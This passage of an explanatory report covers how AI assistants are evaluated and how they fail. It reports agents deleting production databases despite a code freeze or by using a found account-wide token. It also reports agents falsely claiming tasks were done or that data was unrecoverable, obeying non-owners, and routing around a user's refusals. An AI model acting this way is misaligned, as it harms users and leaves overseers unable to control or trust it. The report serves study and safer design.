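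The study measured activity and described how decisions were made, but its design cannot show that the agents led to better decisions or better science. All three sessions involved the same scientist and the same instrument, and a language model assigned most of the labels for ideas and decisions. Two models from another company confirmed 79% to 94% of the chains of events they checked, while a human checker confirmed 62% to 86%. A more basic limit is that the record of errors includes only those that someone noticed. The faulty distance setting, for example, would not have been counted if the scientist had not looked at the chart.

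## Deployed assistants and reports of harm

Trials last weeks or months and measure results chosen in advance. An assistant in daily use also encounters situations nobody planned for, and some of its mistakes become public. Electric Elves is an unusually useful case because the researchers who built it also used it and published its failures and their causes.

### Electric Elves in daily use

Each user of Electric Elves had a personal agent called Friday. Friday could postpone or cancel a meeting, volunteer its user to give a talk, order lunch, and post the user's location on a web page. It ran day and night at the University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute and contacted people through office computers, mobile phones and handheld devices. Scerri and colleagues developed their theory of transferring control after an early version of Friday failed.

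That version learned from examples. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded roughly a dozen facts about the situation, then asked the user what to do and whether she wanted it to make such decisions alone in future. It used the answers to build two decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests that lead to a choice. One tree picked the action, and the other determined whether Friday acted alone or left the decision to the user.

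When Friday left a decision to the user, it waited until she answered. If no answer came, her colleagues arrived at the meeting room and wasted their time. The researchers then added a five-minute limit, after which Friday made the decision itself. This helped, but Friday made several serious mistakes once it began to run around the clock. Three of the four described below affected two of the researchers.

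| What Friday did | Why | What the redesigned version does instead |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled a meeting with the division director | It had drawn too broad a rule from its examples | Asks the user first, because a wrong cancellation has a high cost |
| Cancelled the group's weekly research meeting | The five minutes ran out, and it had to choose | Can postpone a meeting to give the user more time to answer |
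| Delayed one meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time | It followed a learned rule that ignored the nuisance to everyone else | Plans ahead and prefers one longer delay |
| Volunteered its user for a talk he did not want to give | It had drawn too broad a rule from a few examples, and the time ran out | Gives the user more time when its own decision is likely to be poor |

The decision trees predicted what the user would want but did not account for how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose the user wanted to cancel in 80% of similar past cases. The tree then cancels, whether the meeting is an informal chat or an appointment with the director. If a needless meeting does 1 unit of harm and wrongly cancelling on the director does 10, cancelling the appointment does 0.2 × 10 = 2 units of harm on average, while keeping it does only 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.

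The 50 delays show what can happen when an agent judges each step separately. Suppose each announcement of a delay causes the other participants 1 unit of annoyance, and each minute of delay causes another 0.1. Postponing by five minutes then causes 1.5 units, which may well be better than starting without someone important. But if that person turns out to be an hour late, twelve such delays cause 18 units, while a single one-hour delay would have caused 7.

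The redesigned Friday chose its actions by solving a Markov decision process with penalties for wrong decisions, postponements and keeping people waiting. It could postpone the same meeting at most three times. Users could also add safety constraints, such as the ban on lunchtime meetings. Another example required Friday to consult its user five minutes before a meeting if it had already told the others whether she would attend. If the constraints ruled out every action in some situation, Friday also avoided any earlier action that might lead to that situation.

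Regular use by the whole group began only after this redesign. Between June and December 2000, ten users' agents monitored nearly 700 meetings. For most users, about half the meetings were rescheduled or did not take place, and Friday usually made at least half of these changes on its own. The agents also chose the speaker for five of seven research talks. People chose the speakers for the other two because of exceptional circumstances, such as a first-time visitor.

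Scerri and colleagues report that the agents never repeated the earlier mistakes. The remaining errors were typically small, such as asking the user a few minutes sooner than necessary. Group members ordered lunch through their agents so often that a local restaurant owner joked about marketing to computers, and they sent each other very few emails about delays.

The system also had drawbacks that its reward function did not include. Users felt they had less privacy because their agents constantly published their locations, and there were concerns about the security of the credit card numbers used to order lunch. Although the assistant was supposed to adapt to its users, some people began arriving a minute or two early in case their agents decided they were late and postponed the meeting.

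This record is strong evidence about what went wrong, because the researchers could inspect the rules behind each failure, but weaker evidence that the final system made the group more productive. Nobody compared the group with a similar one that had no agents, and the researchers were judging their own work. They also changed several things at once and did not publish how often the early version had failed, so readers cannot tell how much each change contributed.

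### Two deleted databases

Friday chose from a short list of actions, but a coding agent can write and run almost any command its access allows, so one bad decision can do far more damage.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs SaaStr, a community for software entrepreneurs, was testing Replit's agent, which builds software from requests in ordinary language. According to Fortune (2025), Lemkin's project was under a "code and action freeze" meant to prevent any changes to the live system. The agent deleted the live database anyway, including data on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies.

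The agent then told Lemkin that Replit's rollback function could not restore the data. This was false, and Lemkin recovered the data himself. The rollback function limited the damage, but the agent's answer could have stopped him from trying it. He told Fortune that, knowing what he knows now, he would have challenged what the agent said.

Much of the public discussion concerned the agent's statement that it had "panicked". A language model produces such an explanation when asked, and the explanation may have little to do with what caused the deletion. The commands and the instructions that preceded them would be better evidence. The Stack points out that Lemkin did not publish his exact prompts or the full sequence of events. It also doubts that a quickly built test project counts as "production", and notes that Replit's documentation described the rollback function. The Register's *Vibe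 coding service Replit deleted user’s production database, faked data* (2025) presents the deletion as Lemkin's claim.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, acknowledged that the agent had deleted data from the production database and wrote that this should never have been possible. Replit began separating development databases from live ones automatically, improved its rollback system, and started work on a mode that lets users plan with the agent without risking their code. These changes suggest that the freeze was an instruction to the agent rather than a technical lock. The constraints in Electric Elves were stricter, because the software that computed Friday's policy excluded any policy that broke them.

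The second case involved PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. In April 2026, its founder reported that a coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, had deleted the company's production database and its backups. Crane writes in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that some of these rental companies cannot operate without the software. According to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), the agent had misinterpreted a routine task, and the resulting outage lasted 30 hours.

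The agent had found an access token, a kind of password for programs, on a developer's computer. The token was valid for the company's whole account at Railway, its cloud provider, and the agent used it to send a delete command. Data deleted through Railway's website remained recoverable for 48 hours, but the interface for programs had no such delay. Railway still restored the data, "apparently in full" according to Tom's Hardware. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announced that deletions through the interface for programs would also be reversible for 48 hours.

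The companies disagree about who was responsible. Crane blames the agent, Railway's interface and an industry that he believes advertises safety faster than it delivers it. In Railway's account, Abdelwahab writes that the interface carried out any command that came with a valid token, as it always had. He adds that Railway already had many of the necessary protections, but the agent bypassed them by using an older part of the interface. Both have an interest in where the blame falls, but their accounts are compatible. The agent should not have sent the command, and a token with narrower access or a delay before deletion would have made the mistake much less harmful.

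Suppose a permanent loss costs 1,000 and undoing a deletion costs 10. If someone notices the mistake within 48 hours 98% of the time, the expected cost of a wrong deletion falls from 1,000 to 0.98 × 10 + 0.02 × 1,000 ≈ 30. The reduction is large for a live database, because customers notice within minutes that it is missing, but much smaller for an old archive that nobody opens for months.

### Agents with email and file access

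Both cases came to light because of a dramatic failure. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) looked for failures deliberately. For two weeks, twenty researchers interacted with six agents that had email accounts, file storage, long-term memory and broad control of their own computers. Some researchers used the agents normally, while others tried to make them fail. The agents ran on separate machines to protect the researchers' files.

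The paper describes eleven cases. Agents obeyed people who were not their owners, disclosed private information, took destructive actions, used computing resources without limit and passed unsafe practices on to each other. In several cases, an agent reported that it had finished a task when it had not. One agent wanted to keep something confidential but had no tool for deleting email, so it disabled its entire email program without properly checking that the information was gone. Its owner could have lost a working email program without the information being kept secret.

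A false report of success can do more harm than an obvious failure, because the user has no reason to check. If the consultant's assistant says it has told the client about a new meeting time, she will not call him herself.

The agents also refused some harmful requests and resisted several attempts to manipulate them. They rarely took the initiative, even when their owners had told them to act independently, and usually asked for detailed instructions. Shapira and colleagues think faults in the scheduling software may partly explain this. They also conclude that the agents could not reliably recognise when a task was beyond their abilities or when they should defer to their owners. An agent can therefore ask many questions and still omit the important one, as some of the language models in the benchmarks did.

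The study cannot show how common these failures are, because the researchers chose cases that illustrate what can go wrong. A single example is enough to prove that a weakness exists. The researchers also gave the agents far more access than a careful company would.

### How people supervise agents

An agent that asks permission before risky actions is safer only if the person considers the request. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others about the permission requests they receive from agents. Of those surveyed, 107 answered the questions about permissions, some of which allowed more than one answer.

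| What the practitioners reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Read permission requests carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Approve them by default | 20.6% |
| Have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| Are more willing to allow read-only access | 98.1% |
| Are less willing to let an agent delete files | 69.2% |
| Would never let an agent delete anything | 23.4% |
| Would never allow access to sensitive data | 61.7% |
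| Would never give an agent full control of the system | 56.1% |

People do distinguish between safe and dangerous requests, much as the theory recommends. About three quarters said they check requests to write, delete or gain wider powers more carefully. But their attention also depends on things unrelated to the risk. One interviewee said that clicking every ten seconds defeats the purpose of using an agent, and another hardly reviews anything when a deadline is three hours away.

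Approving individual requests is only one form of supervision. In the survey, 69.2% of respondents said they interrupt or redirect an agent while it works, 52.3% check the result at the end, 50.5% set limits in advance, and 40.2% sometimes let an agent run with little monitoring. Checking at the end works well for a draft report, but it would have been too late to prevent the harm at PocketOS.

An agent may also have permission to do things its user doesn't intend. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it also changed others. Another refused several of an agent's requests, and the agent stopped asking and found a different way to continue. He could not tell whether it was still respecting the limits he had tried to set. If the consultant refuses to let her assistant read a client's private calendar, she probably also doesn't want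 it to get the same information from the client's secretary. Salerno and colleagues suggest that users should be able to reject a whole approach as well as a single action.

The survey has important limits because its participants were volunteers, many recruited through professional contacts and social media, who described their own behaviour. Of the 115 participants, 73% said they fully understood what their agents do, while almost half of the interviewees described their understanding as partial or absent. The survey participants may know more than the interviewees, but people also tend to overestimate their understanding, so the share who read requests carefully may also be lower than the 47.7% who say they do.

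Usage data from companies could show what people do, but little of it is public. Salerno and colleagues cite one such figure: users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, approve 93% of its permission requests. They connect this with fatigue, but it is impossible to tell from the approval rate alone whether users are careless. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful and users approve 93% of the harmless ones. Their overall approval rate will be 93.0% if they approve every harmful request and 92.9% if they reject every one. To measure how well users supervise the agent, a company would have to report how often they stop harmful requests.

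An experiment by Yan, which Salerno and colleagues also cite, comes closer to this. In it, 113 people supervised a simulated day of an agent's work. Some approved actions one by one, some relied on another model to review them, and some wrote rules in advance. The rules stopped fewer overreaching actions than either other method. People had chosen "ask me" for most of their rules, and when the agent asked, they approved most of the overreaching actions. Rules written in advance protect people only if they allow or forbid an action outright, as a ban on lunchtime meetings does.

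Early users of OpenClaw, the open-source software behind the agents in *Agents of Chaos*, also cared about such limits. In *Human Control Is the Anchor, Not the Answer*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) analysed the first week of discussions on OpenClaw's Reddit forum. They classified about 55% of the discussion threads under human control, which included approvals, checkpoints and ways to undo mistakes. The discussions don't show whether users had set any limits on their own agents.

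### Full autonomy and the cost of waiting

In *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed*, Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) rank systems by how much control people give up. The levels range from models whose output has no effect on what a program does next to models that write and run new code. The paper defines full autonomy as the ability to write and run new code beyond limits people have set in advance. An agent can therefore act without asking and still not be fully autonomous. Friday, for example, often changed meetings on its own, but it could only use actions its designers had written.

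Mitchell and colleagues reviewed products and research and considered how autonomy affects 14 values. They found that greater autonomy can increase both the benefits and the risks for some values, such as efficiency, but they argue that it increases the risks to safety, privacy and security. People can write safeguards only for situations they foresee, and an agent that creates its own code can produce situations they did not. The researchers found no clear benefit from full autonomy that would justify this added risk, and they prefer semi-autonomous systems that leave people some control.

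They support this with a false alarm from 1980, when computers indicated that more than 2,000 Soviet missiles were approaching North America. Bomber crews rushed to their stations, but people checked the warning against other systems and found the error. An automatic response might have started a nuclear war.

Supporters of full autonomy argue that it could compensate for human errors and irrationality, or that it is part of an artificial general intelligence that might help solve problems such as hunger and climate change. Mitchell and colleagues reply that people should keep some control even over such a system.

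Electric Elves shows, as the 1980 example does not, that human control causes problems whenever the human is busy, asleep or out of reach, often for other people. The first version of Friday left some decisions entirely to its user, and a room full of people had to wait for an answer.

This does not refute Mitchell and colleagues, who want clear boundaries and reliable ways to override an agent rather than human approval of every step. The redesigned Friday had boundaries that its users could set. It is harder to decide what an agent should do when nobody answers. In 1980, waiting was clearly right because a mistaken launch would have been irreversible and people could check other sensors. When a colleague is late, an agent can postpone the meeting, which is easier to put right than cancelling it. At PocketOS, waiting for a developer would probably have taken minutes or hours, far less than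 the 30-hour outage.

A sensible default is for the agent to take the action that is easiest to reverse until a person can decide. Sometimes no option is easy to reverse. If an intruder is copying a company's customer records at night, shutting the system down stops the business, while waiting lets the intruder take the records. The company therefore has to decide in advance how much authority to give its agent.

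The argument against full autonomy also has weaknesses. It rests on a review of possible benefits and risks, without measurements of how quickly either grows, so it cannot show at which level of autonomy an agent begins to do more harm than good. Its definition of full autonomy is hard to apply. The agents in the two database cases could write and run commands, but whether they exceeded preset limits depends on whether a freeze or a forgotten token counts as a limit. And if supervisors approve most of the overreach they see, as in Yan's experiment, a semi-autonomous agent may be less safe than its design suggests. This is a reason to limit what an agent can access as well as asking a person for approval.

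### What incident reports leave out

Details in incident records can be wrong. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor of AI incidents with partly AI-written summaries. The OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025) calls Lemkin's data loss permanent, although he recovered the data. The monitor's entry on PocketOS also lists significant data loss, although Railway restored the database. The summaries may date from before the recoveries, but a researcher who relied on them could wrongly count both losses as permanent.

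The selection of cases is a bigger problem. The AI Incident Database, another public collection, includes The Register's article about Replit. Such collections depend heavily on press coverage, and in both database cases the owner was a company founder who publicised what had happened. If her assistant sends an invitation to the wrong client, the consultant will probably apologise to him and tell nobody else. Companies may also prefer to keep a serious failure private.

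Nobody can turn a number of reports into a rate without knowing how many cases go unreported and how often people use the assistants. Suppose ten deletions by coding agents become public in a year. If agents worked on a million tasks and 1% of deletions became public, there were 1,000 deletions, or one in every 1,000 tasks. If they worked on 100 million tasks and half of the deletions became public, there were 20, or one in every five million tasks. These two rates differ by a factor of 5,000, yet both fit the same ten reports. An increase in reports may mean that agents have become more dangerous, that more people use them, or that journalists have become more interested.

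People are also more likely to report sudden harm with an obvious cause. A deleted database makes a better story than eight people waiting an hour in a meeting room, or a consultant gradually losing the ability to judge her assistant's work. Incident records therefore probably miss much of the harm from agents that ask too often, wait too long or slowly change what their users do.

Harm that an assistant prevents is even less visible. If an agent notices that a backup has failed and repairs it, there is no loss to report. Stories such as the Nairobi clinical officer's are exceptions. People also delete databases by mistake, so finding out whether agents cause more of these losses than they prevent would require counting them in similar teams with and without agents.

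## How a designer can evaluate an assistant

Before testing the consultant's scheduling assistant, a designer should write down which outcome it is supposed to improve, whose outcome that is, and which harms are serious enough to outweigh many small gains. The designer can't count benefits and losses without defining them, and doing so in advance removes the temptation to pick whichever measure turned out well.

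*A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations* (Israelsen, Ahmed and colleagues, 2024) calls such a requirement a competency standard. Its example is a self-driving truck that delivers doughnuts while a motorcycle gang tries to steal them. A dispatcher, the bakery's owner and a city official might each judge the truck by something different, such as delivery time, damaged doughnuts or complaints about its driving. A standard also depends on the conditions of use, because a truck that does well on one road network may fail on another.

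For the consultant's assistant, the standard might specify:

- the outcomes: the hours she spends on scheduling, and the share of meetings that take place and prove useful;
- the people: the consultant, her clients and the colleagues who share her calendar;
- serious harms: a lost client, a disclosed secret or a missed contract deadline;
- the conditions: up to 40 meetings a week, in English, with clients in three time zones.

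### The person, the agent and the pair

The designer then compares the consultant alone, the agent alone and the two together on the same tasks, which shows what each contributes. *Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person or the AI alone.

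*A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024), an earlier paper from the same group, describes a suitable design. In its hypothetical experiment, 200 people each predict whether 20 defendants will be re-arrested. They judge all 20 cases alone, then judge them again with an AI recommendation. This produces 4,000 records, each containing the person's initial answer, the recommendation, the final decision and the truth. A designer needs the initial answer to distinguish people who followed the advice from those who had already reached the same conclusion.

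With this design, people may do better the second time because they have had practice, and they may be more reluctant to change an answer once they have committed to it. A designer can check for both effects by giving a separate, randomly chosen group the advice from the start. Fixing the list of tasks before anyone knows which ones will involve the assistant also helps, because developers in METR's second trial held back tasks they did not want to do without AI.

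### Separating a decision from its luck

Guo and colleagues illustrate their method with the choice of whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet without one has a payoff of −100, carrying one on a dry day has a payoff of −50, and the other two outcomes have a payoff of 0. If the forecast gives a 40% chance of rain, the average payoff is 0.4 × (−100) = −40 for leaving the umbrella at home and 0.6 × (−50) = −30 for taking it. Taking it is the right decision, even though it will be unnecessary on 60% of such days.

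Researchers often measure reliance on AI in a way that ignores this distinction. Under the traditional definitions in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people over-rely on AI when they accept an incorrect recommendation and under-rely on it when they reject a correct one. On most of these days, a person who sensibly follows advice to take an umbrella would therefore count as over-reliant. More data would not fix this, because the same good decision would still be classified as a mistake.

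A designer can instead judge a decision by the information available when the person made it. Guo and colleagues do this with a rational benchmark, which is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees the same case, the person's own answer and the AI's recommendation. This decision-maker knows how often the person and the AI are each right in each kind of case, and always picks the answer with the higher expected payoff. No real person has this knowledge, so the benchmark is an upper limit, and it would be unfair to expect the consultant to reach it.

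### Too much reliance, or reliance on the wrong advice

In the earlier example of complementarity, the agent alone was right in 85 of 100 cases and the consultant alone in 75. Suppose each case is a choice between two meeting times. They agree on 70 and disagree on 30, and the agent is right in 20 of the disagreements. Now add one detail, which is whether the client is new or regular:

| Disagreements about | Number | Agent right | Consultant right |
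|---|---|---|---|
| New clients | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Regular clients | 10 | 2 | 8 |

An ideal decision-maker would follow the agent on new clients and the consultant on regular ones. She would be right in 65 + 18 + 8 = 91 cases, which is the rational benchmark, R. The rational baseline, R₀, is the score from always following the one that is better overall, here 85. The difference, Δ = 6, is the most that combining the agent and the consultant can add.

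Guo and colleagues define the reliance level as the chance that the person chooses the AI's answer when it differs from her own:

γ = P(final decision = AI's answer | AI's answer ≠ her own answer)

The ideal level here is 20 / 30, or 67%. Suppose the consultant follows the agent in 80% of disagreements, whether the client is new or regular. By this definition she over-relies on it, and her actual score, B, is 83.

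To find out how much of her loss comes from the level itself, the researchers calculate a further benchmark, R_m. This is the best score that anyone could reach while following the agent in 80% of disagreements. Such a person would follow it on all 20 new clients and on only four regular ones, and would be right in 88.6 cases on average. The total loss then splits in two:

reliance loss = (R − R_m) / Δ = (91 − 88.6) / 6 = 40%

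discrimination loss = (R_m − B) / Δ = (88.6 − 83) / 6 = 93%

Reliance loss comes from following the agent too often or too rarely, and discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases. The two losses together exceed 100% because the consultant does worse with the agent than the agent does alone.

The traditional definitions give confusing guidance in this case. They make over-reliance appear to be the main problem, because she accepts bad advice in eight cases and rejects good advice in four. If a trainer persuaded her to follow the agent in only 67% of disagreements, and she still ignored the type of client, her score would fall from 83 to about 82. Telling her that the agent is weak on regular clients could raise her score to 91.

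Guo and colleagues reanalysed three published experiments in this way. In one, by Lai and Tan, people judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. The AI was so much better than the participants that R was barely above R₀. Even an ideal decision-maker would have gained little from the participants' answers, so the experiment was poorly suited to studying complementarity. Participants did better when told the AI's accuracy than when shown a heatmap of the words behind its answer. The reliance loss was similar in both conditions, but the discrimination loss was smaller when they knew the accuracy.

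The second experiment, by Bansal and colleagues, used questions from the American law school admission test and an AI about as accurate as the participants. People working with the AI did better than either did alone, but achieved only a small part of the possible gain. Bansal and colleagues had suspected that explanations made people rely too much on the AI. In the reanalysis, people did rely on it too much, but this did little harm. Most of the loss came from misjudging which of its recommendations to accept. Explanations that show where the AI is likely to fail may therefore be more useful than attempts to raise or lower overall trust.

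In the third study, by Fogliato and colleagues, people assessed the risk that a defendant would be re-arrested. They did better when they gave a probability than when they had to answer yes or no. A designer who asks only for yes-or-no decisions may therefore underestimate what users know.

R is hard to estimate when no two cases are alike. If the ideal decision-maker could learn from every detail of the test data, she could memorise who was right each time, and her score in the example would be 95 instead of 91. Guo and colleagues treat this score as an upper limit. For a lower limit, they group similar cases, find the best choice for each group and check it on other data. Their main results use the upper limit, but they report that grouping led to the same conclusions. However, grouping needs a lot of data. Even if the agent and the consultant were equally good at judging regular clients,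 the consultant would, by chance, be right in at least eight of ten disagreements about 5% of the time.

### Finding information that nobody uses

The reliance framework shows how much a pair loses, but not which information would help. In their later paper, Guo and colleagues measure what a piece of information V could add to a set of existing decisions D:

value of V = R(D and V) − R(D)

R(D) is the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only the consultant's decisions, and R(D and V) is the average payoff of one who also sees V. The difference between the two is small if the consultant has already used V well, because her decisions then reflect it, or if V is irrelevant to the result.

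To calculate the value of V, a designer trains one program to predict the result from the decisions alone and another to predict it from the decisions plus V. The designer then finds the best action in each case according to each program's predictions. The value of V is the average difference in payoff between the two sets of actions. The designer should test both programs on cases they were not trained on and check that their probabilities are accurate.

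In the example, let D be the agent's answers. Adding only the consultant's answers to D produces no more correct decisions, because the agent is right in most of their disagreements. Adding only the type of client doesn't help either, provided the agent is usually right about regular clients too. Adding both produces 6 more correct decisions in 100. *Unexploited Information Value in Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) divides such gains using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages what each item adds over every order of adding them. Under this rule, the consultant's answers and the type of client would each be credited with 3 of the 6. But the method can only find combinations of recorded information. If nobody had recorded which clients were regular, the consultant's answers would seem to add nothing.

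Guo and colleagues also tested the idea on people recruited online. Participants improved more over their unaided performance when the AI had more information that their own judgements lacked. They also improved more when an explanation highlighted this information than when they saw only a standard explanation of the AI's prediction. *ComplLLM* (2026) extends the approach to text by training language models to point out useful signals that were not used in existing decisions. In each case, the value of the information is calculated for ideal use, so a designer still has to test whether people can use it.

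### How an agent can estimate its own competence

These tests describe an assistant's performance over many cases, but the consultant has to decide whether to trust it with the job in front of her. Israelsen and colleagues' framework, factorised machine self-confidence, breaks an agent's estimate of its own competence into five factors:

| Factor | Question for the consultant's assistant |
|---|---|
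| Alignment with the user's intent | Has it understood what she wants from the week? |
| Model and data validity | Do clients reply and travel as its model predicts? |
| Solver quality | Is its plan close to the best one it could have found? |
| Expected outcome | How likely is the plan to meet her standard, and by how much? |
| Past experience | How did it do on similar jobs? |

Israelsen and colleagues work out solver quality and expected outcome in detail. To assess the expected outcome, the evaluator sets a minimum acceptable result, and the agent simulates the task many times using its own plan. It then calculates two averages over all the simulations. G is the average amount by which results exceed the minimum, counting the others as zero, and L is the average amount by which they fall short. In its simplest form, the score is

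outcome assessment = (G − L) / (G + L)

The score runs from −1 (certain to fall short of the minimum) to 1 (certain to exceed it). If a plan has an even chance of ending 25 above the minimum or 5 below it, the expected gain G is 12.5, the expected shortfall L is 2.5, and the score is 0.67. A simple count of successes would give even odds and ignore the larger gain. But the score does not reflect scale, since an even chance of gaining or losing 1 scores 0, and so does an even chance of gaining or losing 1,000.

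A low score can have different causes. On one simulated map, the score was negative because the job was hard, and the gang caught the truck slightly more often than not even when the truck had the best possible plan. On an easier map, the score was −1 because the planning program had not finished its calculations. The agent should therefore also report solver quality, which it estimates by comparing its simulated results with those expected from a trusted planning program.

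A designer can check an agent's estimates of its chance of success with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. Lower scores are better. If an agent always claims a 90% chance of success but succeeds only 60% of the time, its Brier score is 0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.81 = 0.33. Claiming 60% would have given 0.24. The score measures how accurately an agent predicts its success, not how often it succeeds, so an agent that always fails and always predicts failure gets a perfect 0.

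Tests with people suggest that such reports can help. In a study that Israelsen and colleagues summarise, 255 people recruited online decided whether to send out the doughnut truck or cancel the trip. They earned money for successful deliveries and paid a large penalty if the gang caught the truck or a small one for cancelling. Those who saw both the outcome and the solver reports completed significantly more deliveries on average than the other groups, though their trust in the agent was only slightly higher.

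Conlon, Szafir and Ahmed (2022), in *Investigating the Effects of Robot Proficiency Self-Assessment on Trust and Performance*, had 155 people guide a simulated robot past craters, either by steering it themselves or by letting it drive. Sometimes the robot first reported its confidence, but for some participants the researchers had replaced its real estimates with random ones. Teams failed significantly less often with real estimates than with no report, although they also abandoned more missions. The statistical test treated 904 missions as independent, so, as in Rodriguez's experiment, it overstates how certain the result is. The increase in trust was not significant.

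The participants tended to follow the reports whether or not they were accurate. A badly calibrated self-assessment could therefore do more harm than no self-assessment, because it can lead people to hand over the jobs that the agent does badly.

This method also needs a model that the agent can use to simulate results, and Israelsen and colleagues acknowledge that agents without one are much harder to assess. The language models that DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested often invented accuracy figures that were too high, so a designer should check any confidence figure a language-model assistant gives against its actual results.

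### Rare harm

An assistant can succeed almost every time and still do more harm than good. Suppose it handles 1,000 tasks and each saves the consultant 10 units, but two of them also involve an irreversible error that costs 6,000. The total is

1,000 × 10 − 2 × 6,000 = −2,000

The assistant's success rate is 99.8%, yet the user would have been better off without it. If the minimum acceptable result is zero and the agent's simulations include the assistant's errors at the right rate, the outcome assessment is −0.09. If the simulations leave the errors out, the score is a perfect 1.

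A short test would probably miss the problem. If each task has a 0.2% chance of such an error and tasks are independent, the chance of seeing none in 200 tasks is 0.998²⁰⁰, or about 67%. To show with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 0.2%, a designer needs n error-free tasks, where

0.998ⁿ ≤ 0.05

This gives n ≈ 1,500. A convenient approximation is that n error-free tasks limit the rate to about 3 / n.

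Even this is not enough here, because an assistant with an error rate of 0.2% loses money. The break-even rate is 10 / 6,000, or one error in 600 tasks. To show that an assistant's rate is below this, the designer needs about 1,800 error-free tasks, or about 2,850 tasks in all if one error occurs. Many good assistants would also fail the 1,800-task test. An assistant that makes one error in every 2,000 tasks is worth 7 units a task on average, but has only a 41% chance of completing 1,800 tasks without an error.

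Testing the dangerous tasks separately can considerably reduce the number of test tasks needed. Suppose only 5% of tasks involve an action that the consultant cannot reverse, such as accepting a contract, and the other 95% cannot cause serious harm. One error in 600 tasks then corresponds to one in 30 dangerous tasks, and 89 error-free dangerous tasks are enough to rule out a higher rate. This requires knowing which tasks are dangerous, which can be difficult. At PocketOS, for example, the agent deleted the database during what was supposed to be a routine task.

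The calculation is also valid only if the test resembles real use. If all 1,800 tasks come from the same ten clients, they provide far less information than 1,800 varied ones. Adding more English-language tasks won't show how the assistant will perform for a client who writes in Japanese.

### From the test to daily use

Running all 1,800 tasks with real clients would defeat the purpose of the test. At an error rate of 0.2%, the assistant would make 3.6 irreversible errors on average, which would cost 21,600 units. A designer can avoid most of this harm by releasing the assistant in stages:

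1. The assistant records what it would do, while the consultant does the work herself.
2. It makes suggestions, and she decides.
3. It takes actions that are easy to undo, such as moving an internal meeting.
4. It takes irreversible actions, with her approval or within fixed limits.

The assistant should move to the next stage only if it has met the standard written down at the start. Most of the 1,800 tasks can be done in the first stage, where mistakes do no harm, but somebody has to notice the mistakes. If a reviewer notices only half of the serious errors, the designer needs about 3,600 tasks without a detected error to reach the same confidence. The designer also cannot learn from the first stage how clients would have reacted to the assistant's messages, or whether the consultant would have read a proposal before approving it.

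After release, the designer needs logs detailed enough to reconstruct each decision. For every action, the log should record what the assistant had read, the options and probabilities it used, the instructions and permissions in force, the model version, the person's response and the resulting change. An explanation that a language model writes afterwards cannot replace these logs, as became clear in the argument over Replit's "panicked" agent.

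Someone also has to review the assistant's logs. Checking only the actions that looked risky would miss errors among the rest, so the reviewer also needs random checks like those of Kiyani and colleagues. If the reviewer examines a random one in 20 of the apparently safe actions and finds three errors, there are probably about 60 errors among all the apparently safe actions.

A test result becomes less reliable as conditions change. *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment* (Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir, 2024) proposes a way for a robot to detect this during a task. The robot compares each observation with its own predictions using the surprise index, which is the total probability of the results less likely than the one that occurred. Suppose an assistant's model gives a client a 70% chance of replying within an hour, 25% later the same day, 4% the next day and 1%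 never. If the client replies the next day, the index is 0.01. When the index falls below a limit set by the designer, the robot simulates the rest of its task again and reports a new assessment of the likely outcome. This requires less computing than constant reassessment, but errors in the model about things the robot does not monitor will not trigger a reassessment.

The designer should test the assistant again after other changes. A company that replaces the underlying model should repeat the saved tasks, because models differ widely in how readily they hand over decisions. Users can change too, which the saved tasks do not measure. A consultant who read every proposal in March may approve them all without reading them by September. To check for this, the designer can occasionally insert wrong proposals that the software will not carry out, and count how many the consultant rejects. The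 designer should tell her in advance that this may happen.

### Cost, disagreement and other people's losses

The most obvious objection is that the test takes too long. Reviewing 1,800 tasks at five minutes each takes 150 hours, and comparing the person, the agent and the pair adds more. This time is well spent for an assistant with 1,000 users who each give it 1,000 tasks a year, since an average loss of 2 units a task would come to 2 million units a year. But if the assistant is for one consultant, the test would involve more tasks than she has in a year. Its designer does better to prevent it from taking irreversible actions, which makes most of the test unnecessary.

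People may also disagree about the utilities. One partner in the consultant's firm might value a lost client at 3,000 units, another at 4,500 and a third at 6,000. With two such errors in 1,000 tasks, the assistant is worthwhile if each error loses less than 5,000 units. The first two partners can therefore agree to use it without settling on a figure. Only the third has a reason to object, and the partners can limit their discussion to whether the loss is above or below 5,000. Israelsen and colleagues similarly suggest varying the minimum acceptable result to see how the agent's confidence changes. This approach works less well for harms that people refuse to put on the same scale as saved time, such as a breach of confidence. For those, the designer can set a fixed limit that applies however much time the assistant saves.

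Harm to third parties is harder to deal with because the people harmed usually take no part in the test. Suppose that, of the 6,000 units lost in each error, 5,000 fall on a client and 1,000 on the consultant. Over 1,000 tasks she gains 10,000 − 2,000 = 8,000 units, while the clients lose 10,000. The assistant would pass a test that measures only her results, and she would probably be pleased with it. The designer can report the two totals separately and ask some clients which risks they would accept, but cannot consult everyone the assistant may later contact. If the firm had to compensate clients for these losses, it would have a financial reason to look for them before release.
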